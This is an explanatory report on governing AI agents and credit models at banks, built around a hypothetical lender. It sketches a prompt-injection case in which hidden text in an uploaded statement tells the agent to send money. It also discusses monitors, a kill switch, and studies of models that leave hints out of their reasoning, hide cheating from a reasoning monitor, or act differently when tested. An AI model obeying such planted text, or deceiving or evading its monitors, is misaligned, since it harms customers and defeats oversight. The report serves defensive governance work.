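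For each step, Northmere logs

- the agent's identifier, and the versions of its model and prompt;
- the tool it used, the data it received and any action the software blocked;
- the reasoning it wrote out;
- the adviser's decision, and how long she took;
- the message to the customer, and the outcome the agent recorded.

The recorded outcome can reveal a misunderstanding, such as a case marked "resolved" because the customer stopped replying. Blocked actions may reveal an attack. For example, a fraudster could upload a bank statement with hidden text that instructs the agent to send £5,000 to a new account. The agent might try to obey, but it cannot change bank details or make a refund without staff. The log would record the attempt, and the hash chain that protects credit decisions can also protect the log.

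### Identity, permissions and certification

If an agent used an employee's login, the log would attribute the agent's actions to the employee. The Financial Stability Board therefore suggests giving each agent its own identifier. It also recommends least privilege, where an agent gets only the permissions it needs for its task. Staff should watch for requests beyond those permissions, since an agent that starts reading customer records more widely may be drifting from its purpose or under an attacker's control.

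Banks that use agents have added details to their inventories, such as the tools each agent can access, its components and its limits. When several business lines use the same agent, some banks track its permitted uses and known risks separately from each use case. A few of the more mature banks certify agents, reviewing each one and approving it for use within set bounds. Northmere's agent might be certified for credit cards but would need a new review before the mortgage team could use it, because a bad plan could cause a customer to lose their home.

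A certificate should lapse whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change, and on a fixed date even if nothing changes. Breeden cited measurements showing that the length of software tasks the latest AI models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year, so after a vendor's update an agent may be able to do things that nobody considered at the last annual review.

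Two certified agents can cause harm together even when each works within its bounds. For example, Northmere's agent might pause a customer's reminders while a separate collections agent detects a missed payment and prepares his debt for sale. The Financial Stability Board suggests testing how agents interact before and after launch. In this case, a shared marker on the customer's account would prevent the conflict.

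Customers may soon have their own agents deal with firms. So far, consumers have mainly used agents for recommendations and made the transactions themselves, but Breeden said that firms were working to automate the transactions too. She listed unsettled questions about how people give consent, particularly for several transactions at once, and who is liable for a mistake. If the man's own agent accepted the £90 plan without showing it to him, Northmere could have a record of an agreement he never saw. For now, Northmere should ask customers to confirm such plans themselves.

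### Monitoring by machine

The Financial Stability Board accepts that software may have to do much of the monitoring. Suppose Northmere uses a second AI system to scan all 50,000 steps a day, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff receive 90 real alerts and 499 false ones. At 3 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 29 hours a day, which is work for four people. If the monitor wrongly flags 5%, there are almost 2,600 alerts, and reviewing them takes more than 18 people. If managers assign too few people, staff will end up closing alerts without reading them.

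In both cases, ten harmful steps a day get through. A second monitor helps only if it catches some of the steps the first one misses. If it uses the same underlying model as the agent, both may misclassify a redundancy payment as a salary. Northmere should therefore enforce its most important limits with ordinary code. A fixed rule that blocks refunds to new bank accounts may be crude, but a fraudster cannot override it with a persuasive message.

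Alerts also need someone who can act on them. Members of the Consortium worried that using a kill switch to shut down a faulty system could also hold up payments. Similarly, if Northmere stopped its agent halfway through a case, the man might have a plan for £40 while the lender still collected £120 from his account the next morning. The switch should therefore stop new cases and pass unfinished ones to advisers, starting with any that have a payment due.

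Machine monitoring does not change who is accountable. At Northmere, the head of collections would answer for the agent's limits, the number of advisers and any decision to keep the agent running after an alert. A risk manager would answer for the monitor and its thresholds. The Financial Stability Board suggests adapting staff controls and treating agents as "synthetic employees". As with employees, a firm should grant an agent access rights for a job and remove them when the job ends. But a firm cannot discipline software, so every agent needs a named manager who is responsible for it.

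### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many generative models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The Financial Stability Board suggests logging it to help explain outputs, and one member of the Consortium thought it could help firms assess how decisions evolved. An auditor can read this text easily, but the model generates it the same way it generates the answer, and the text may omit what determined the result.

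Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor had chosen a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. Similarly, Northmere's agent might offer a customer less help because of her postcode but write only about her income. Newer models have replaced both of the models tested, so a lender should run this kind of test on the model it uses.

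Recorded reasoning can still expose problems. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), from OpenAI, found that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But a model trained heavily to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning learned to cheat without revealing it there. A bank or vendor that trains an agent to produce tidy explanations could lose this warning in the same way.

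Auditors should therefore treat the reasoning as a lead and test it. If they suspect that the postcode affected a decision, they can rerun the case 100 times with the real postcode and 100 times with another. Suppose the agent recommends refusing help in 40 runs with the real postcode and 12 with the other. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, so the postcode mattered, even if it never appears in the log. The test requires the original model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use, so the test cases should look like ordinary ones.

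### How widely banks use agents

In the 2026 UK survey, agents were already common, but few firms let them approve customer outcomes or move money. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Members of the Consortium expected firms to move towards riskier uses with higher returns over time. They also thought smaller firms might adopt AI faster, rely more on vendors, and struggle to build governance and expertise at the same pace.

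Even an agent that only supports human decisions can have a large influence. At the large bank in the Financial Stability Board draft, analysts approve every fraud rule that an agent proposes, and the agent has helped develop or update three-quarters of the card fraud rules. A survey could reasonably count this as support for human decisions, but it would show the agent's influence better if it asked how many customers the agent's work affects and how often staff reject its proposals.

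## Judging from outside whether the arrangements work

Northmere can count how often its advisers reject an agent's proposals, but customers and supervisors have little reason to trust a lender's own figures. Somebody who did not design the controls has to check them. An internal auditor knows the systems well but works for the lender. A supervisor's examiner has legal powers but often has only a few weeks, and an outside assessor may hope the lender will hire her again. All three can test the controls by drawing past decisions at random, tracing each one back to the model's approval, and asking at every step who could have changed the result.

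### From the customer's letter to the model's approval

The assessor traces each decision from the letter or email that told the customer about it, because even a decision missing from the audit trail produced one. She gets the list of these messages from the company that sends them, and picks the cases herself so that Northmere can't leave out awkward ones. She might pick application 20418, in which the software read a woman's weekly pay as monthly and refused her a card.

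| Step | What the assessor asks for | Who could have changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | The stored reason, to compare with the one in the letter | An underwriter, once the applicant asked for a review |
| Decision | Inputs, versions and score; a replay that gives 7.6% again | Nobody; the software took four seconds |
| Input data | The supplier's format version and the conversion program | Nobody; the inventory names no owner for the feed |
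| Cut-off | Who chose 6%, when and why | Managers of the card business |
| Model | Inventory entry, validation report, unfinished repairs | The validator |
| Approval | The signed approval and its conditions | The chief risk officer |
| Permitted use | The decision to let software refuse people by itself | The board |

Northmere can defend the second row, because software may refuse new applicants as long as they can reach a person afterwards. The third row is a gap, because several people had power over the model but nobody was responsible for the data that caused the refusal.

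A job title is weak proof that someone has power. The assessor should ask each person in the last column to show how they would make the change, and to describe one they made in the past year. She can also have the software refuse an invented applicant, ask an underwriter to reverse the refusal, and check whether an approval letter is produced.

She and Northmere need to agree in advance what counts as a failure. They could reasonably count it as a failure if staff who did not build the model cannot find every item within two working days, or if the replay does not give the original score. Without a time limit, engineers could spend three weeks rebuilding one record from backups and call it a success, though they could never do that for thousands of wrongly refused people.

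### What 59 successful traces prove

If a share *f* of all decisions cannot be traced, the chance that *n* randomly drawn decisions all trace is

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% of a lender's decisions can't be traced, the chance of successfully tracing all 59 in a random sample is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So if all 59 trace, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the lender's decisions are untraceable. To lower that limit to 1%, the assessor would need 299 successful traces. These figures are almost the same whether the lender made 10,000 decisions or ten million.

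One failure among the 59 raises the limit to about 8%. To allow one failure and still claim a limit of 5%, she needs 93 decisions. She has to choose that number before she starts, because a lender that may ask for a fresh 59 after every failure will eventually get a set with no failures by luck.

The result applies only to the kind of decision she sampled. A sample of 59 applications to Northmere would include about 19 refusals and five referrals, but probably no overrides, because underwriters currently override the software in only 16 of 10,000 applications. She should therefore draw separate samples of 59 refusals, 59 referrals and 59 overrides. At three hours each, the 177 traces would take one person about 76 working days.

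A decision can also be fully traceable and still be wrong. While the wage fault was active, about 150 of Northmere's 3,350 daily refusals were mistakes, so a random sample of 59 refusals from that period has a 93% chance of including at least one. The assessor could trace that refusal in full and would notice the mistake only if she also checked the recorded income against a payslip.

### Five grades of evidence

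Few outsiders have months to study one lender, so most published evidence is weaker than a tracing test. An outsider might want to know, for example, whether Northmere's staff could switch off a faulty card model within an hour.

The weakest evidence that oversight works is a stated policy, such as a promise of "robust controls" in the annual report. A survey answer is slightly better because someone had to answer a specific question, though that person may not know the answer or may want their employer to look good. Next is a document review, in which an outsider reads the shutdown procedure and checks that it names someone on duty at weekends. An inspection is stronger still, because an examiner arrives on a Saturday and asks that person to carry out the shutdown on a test system. The strongest evidence is a measured outcome, such as how many customers the last real fault affected before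 somebody stopped the model.

By this ranking, the European Central Bank's investigations of capital models count as inspections, while UK banks' self-assessments for the PRA are close to survey answers. A test with planted errors measures an outcome. Stronger evidence usually covers fewer firms, so a survey can still help identify where to inspect.

### Surveys of bankers

FT Longitude, the research arm of the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries for a report published in October 2026. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, reports that 99% said their banks used AI in decision-making, while 18% said they had operational AI governance. Microsoft and SAS paid for the survey, and SAS sells software for managing models, so the gap is good for its business.

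The fuller wording makes the gap less alarming. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 18% had "fully operational, embedded" governance processes. A bank with sound controls on its credit models but incomplete controls on its chatbots would have had to answer no. Only 26% lacked a dedicated policy on AI model risk, so about three-quarters presumably had one.

Some of the executives' answers also conflict. Gibson reports that 92% of respondents had at least one large language model that was developed or operates outside formal governance. Since 18% said their governance was fully embedded, and the two figures add up to 110%, at least 10% of the executives must have given both answers.

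Some of the other questions are based on the assumption that more automation is better. Only 19% of the banks monitored drift in real time, but a lender that waits a year to learn who defaulted may lose little by checking monthly. Only 36% continuously retrained or updated their models, but a careful lender might avoid this because each new version needs validation. The 42% without defined kill switches are a greater concern, since any bank may need to stop a model quickly.

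A US survey appears to give a higher figure for kill switches. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, covered a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. The company's own summary (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) reports that respondents named the area where their institution was least prepared. About 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators and 34% chose kill switches, and the headline adds these together. A banker whose employer had no kill switch but was even less prepared to report failures would have counted only under reporting, and one whose employer had a poor kill switch might have counted as lacking one. Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* says the respondents were 230 banking professionals, so the percentages are shares of bankers, not of banks.

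Estimates of how many firms use AI vary just as much. In February, Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that 31.8% of 148 financial institutions had put AI or machine learning into production. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, surveyed about 400 institutions in the winter of 2024–25, and roughly half used AI. The 99% in the FT Longitude survey includes the use of older predictive models, which many banks have used for credit for years, and the survey covered only banks.

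Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) reports that only 18% of bank executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. The consultancy sells advice on such controls, so it gains from a low figure, and executives' confidence doesn't show whether their banks would pass. But bankers have little reason to invent doubts about their own controls, so their admissions of weakness are more believable than claims of strength would be.

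The newest Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey has no commercial sponsor, but it was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) shows by appealing for firms to take part. About 99 of the 105 firms that completed the full survey (94%) had AI policies. Depending on the other 91 respondents, the share among all respondents could be anywhere from 50% to 97%. DIGIT reports that only about half of the firms that completed the full survey periodically reviewed their systems, and about half tested for leakage.

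The most worrying answers concern suppliers. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024, although the two surveys had different respondents. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, adds that only 24% of firms said they understood outside systems deeply and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. An assessor who traces a decision at such a firm may be able to identify the supplier but not how its system reached the decision.

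Naming an accountable person does not fix this, because a manager who knows only what the supplier has told her can sign off on a model without being able to question it. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms named a person accountable for AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

### What supervisors found

Australia's conduct regulator, ASIC, looked beyond survey answers in *Beware the gap* (2024), a document review of 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. It analysed information on 624 uses of AI that the firms were operating or developing in December 2023, then interviewed 12 of the firms. Nearly half of the firms had no AI policy that considered fairness, inclusivity or accessibility, according to The Adviser's *ASIC warns of potential AI ‘governance gap’*.

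K&L Gates' *AI and Your Obligations as an Australian Financial Services Licensee* (2024) highlights ASIC's concern about one firm's AI credit-scoring model, which the firm itself described as a "black box". The firm could not explain which inputs affected an applicant's score. This is stronger evidence than the missing policies, because a firm can treat customers fairly without a fairness policy, but it can't tell a refused applicant the real reasons if nobody knows them.

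APRA, which supervises the financial soundness of Australia's banks and insurers, questioned the larger ones and some pension trustees in late 2025 and reported in a letter to the industry on 30 April 2026. Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* reports that APRA found examples of assurance (independent checks such as audits) failing to keep up with the scale, speed and complexity of AI. Smaller institutions may well be further behind because they can afford fewer auditors, though APRA did not test that.

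In the UK, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from supervision, from talks with firms, and from schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, cites a press summary that lists its findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Some of this material comes from supervisory work, so it is stronger evidence than the survey. But examples do not show how common a fault is, and firms that volunteer for a regulator's testing scheme are probably more careful than most.

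In May 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that financial supervisors mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations (GAO-25-107197). It also found that the credit union regulator's guidance on model risk lacked scope and detail, and that the regulator had no authority to examine the technology companies that credit unions rely on, even if an examiner traced a refusal to one of them. The report is based on documents and interviews, so it shows what examiners were able to check but not how well lenders' models worked. Part of it is already out of date, because the banking agencies replaced their own model risk guidance with SR 26-2 eleven months later.

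CFPB examiners went furthest by building their own alternatives to lenders' models. The bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* of January 2025 describes examinations of lenders that used credit scoring models, some with more than 1,000 inputs. At credit card lenders, the examiners found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White ones. Some of the alternative models, which they built with freely available software, reduced these gaps while predicting about as well as the originals.

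The bureau's examination combines an inspection with a measured outcome. A lender can answer a complaint about unequal refusals by arguing that any accurate model would produce them, and the only way to test that argument is to build another model. The examiners told the lenders to search for alternative models themselves and to check whether the reasons in their refusal letters were accurate. The bureau did not name the lenders or report how many it had examined, so outsiders cannot calculate how common these problems are.

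Evidence of this kind may become scarcer. In April 2025 the CFPB's chief legal officer told staff to halve the number of examinations and not to pursue bias cases on statistics alone. A drop in findings over the next few years could therefore reflect fewer examinations rather than better models.

### Fines and settlements

German regulators have fined firms for failing to explain automated refusals. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a man's online credit card application. He had a good credit score and a high regular income, so he asked why. The bank gave him only general information about its scoring and would not explain his case. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not giving adequate reasons when several customers with good credit asked why its software had refused them cards.

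An assessor who started with the letters would have found these faults quickly. A survey would probably have missed them, because both companies could truthfully have said that they answered customers' questions.

A settlement in Massachusetts shows a fault that tracing would not have caught. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. She alleged that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, and that the company had not tested for this effect. A separate rule had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. She also alleged that some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons.

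Suppose two graduates have the same income and debts, but one went to a college where 4% of former students default and the other to one where 12% do. If a lender refuses the second graduate, the audit trail could still link the refusal letter to an approved model without a gap. The assessor would find the problem only if she asked why the model used the college at all, and whether anyone had measured its effect on different groups before the model was approved.

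Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models, set up internal controls and report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the claims. In both countries, regulators took action against firms they already suspected, so the cases show that these failures happen but not how often.

### New York City's hiring audits

Lawmakers could require every lender to hire an outside auditor. New York City has a similar law for hiring software, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from each group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the software.

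Few employers have published the audits and notices that the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such software. Others may have decided that their software was exempt. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if it replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer can therefore argue that its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview, and an outsider cannot easily check.

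Enforcement was weak too. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. Both teams did the same kind of review, which suggests that thoroughness can matter more than the grade of evidence. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

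A law requiring audits of lending decisions could fail if lenders decided which software it covered. They might call a scoring model "decision support", or argue that a fixed cut-off is not a model. A law that covered every refusal of credit and let the supervisor choose the auditor and the sample would be harder to avoid. A small lender might still pay more for the audit than it loses through bad decisions, so a legislature could start with lenders that refuse more than a certain number of applications a year.

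### The sources on the scale

| Source | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' published accounts of their AI committees | Stated policy | The bank chooses what to tell |
| FT Longitude, Wolters Kluwer and Grant Thornton surveys | Survey answer | Sponsors sell related products or advice |
| Bank of England and FCA survey | Survey answer | Voluntary; 105 full responses |
| ASIC's review | Document review with interviews | Firms supplied the information, now three years old |
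| GAO's report | Document review with interviews | Covers supervisors, not lenders' models |
| APRA's findings | Between document review and inspection | Larger institutions only |
| FCA's good and poor practice | Partly inspection | Examples without rates |
| German fines and Earnest settlement | Investigation of a single firm | Regulators already suspected these firms |
| CFPB's findings | Inspection with measured outcomes | Unnamed lenders, no rates |
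| *Null Compliance* | Measured outcome, for publication only | Cannot tell exempt employers from evasive ones |

None of these sources reports how many credit decisions a random sample of lenders could trace, or how many wrong refusals their staff reversed.

### Parliament and the Bank of England

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach to AI that risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It called for AI-specific stress tests and wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by then, which would let the financial regulators oversee the services those companies provide to banks. The committee released the three institutions'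 replies on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

The Bank rejected the charge. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) cited a 2022 discussion paper, the 2023 model risk principles, a survey run every two years, an expert consortium and several roundtables. She added that AI was among the PRA's supervisory priorities for 2026. On stress tests, the Bank was already analysing scenarios and working on simulations of how AI agents might all trade in the same direction during a crisis. The Treasury had not yet designated any critical third party but was gathering evidence.

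The Bank is right that it is doing more than waiting. But most of this work produces the weaker grades of evidence, because the Bank mainly learns from papers, surveys and roundtables what firms intend or believe. Breeden also mentioned supervisory dialogue with individual firms, which could reveal more, but she gave no figures for models inspected or faults corrected. The committee likewise warned of potential harm without estimating how many customers automated decisions had already harmed.

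Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that the Financial Conduct Authority's July review of AI in retail finance followed the MPs' criticism, and its examples of good and poor practice came out in October. The committee may have sped up this work, but regulators often plan such publications long in advance.

Tracing a sample of refusals would give both sides better evidence. The regulators could pick 20 lenders at random, draw 59 refusals from each, and publish how many could be traced, how many relied on wrong data and how many a person could have reversed. At three hours each, the 1,180 traces would take 3,540 hours, or a little over two years of one examiner's time.
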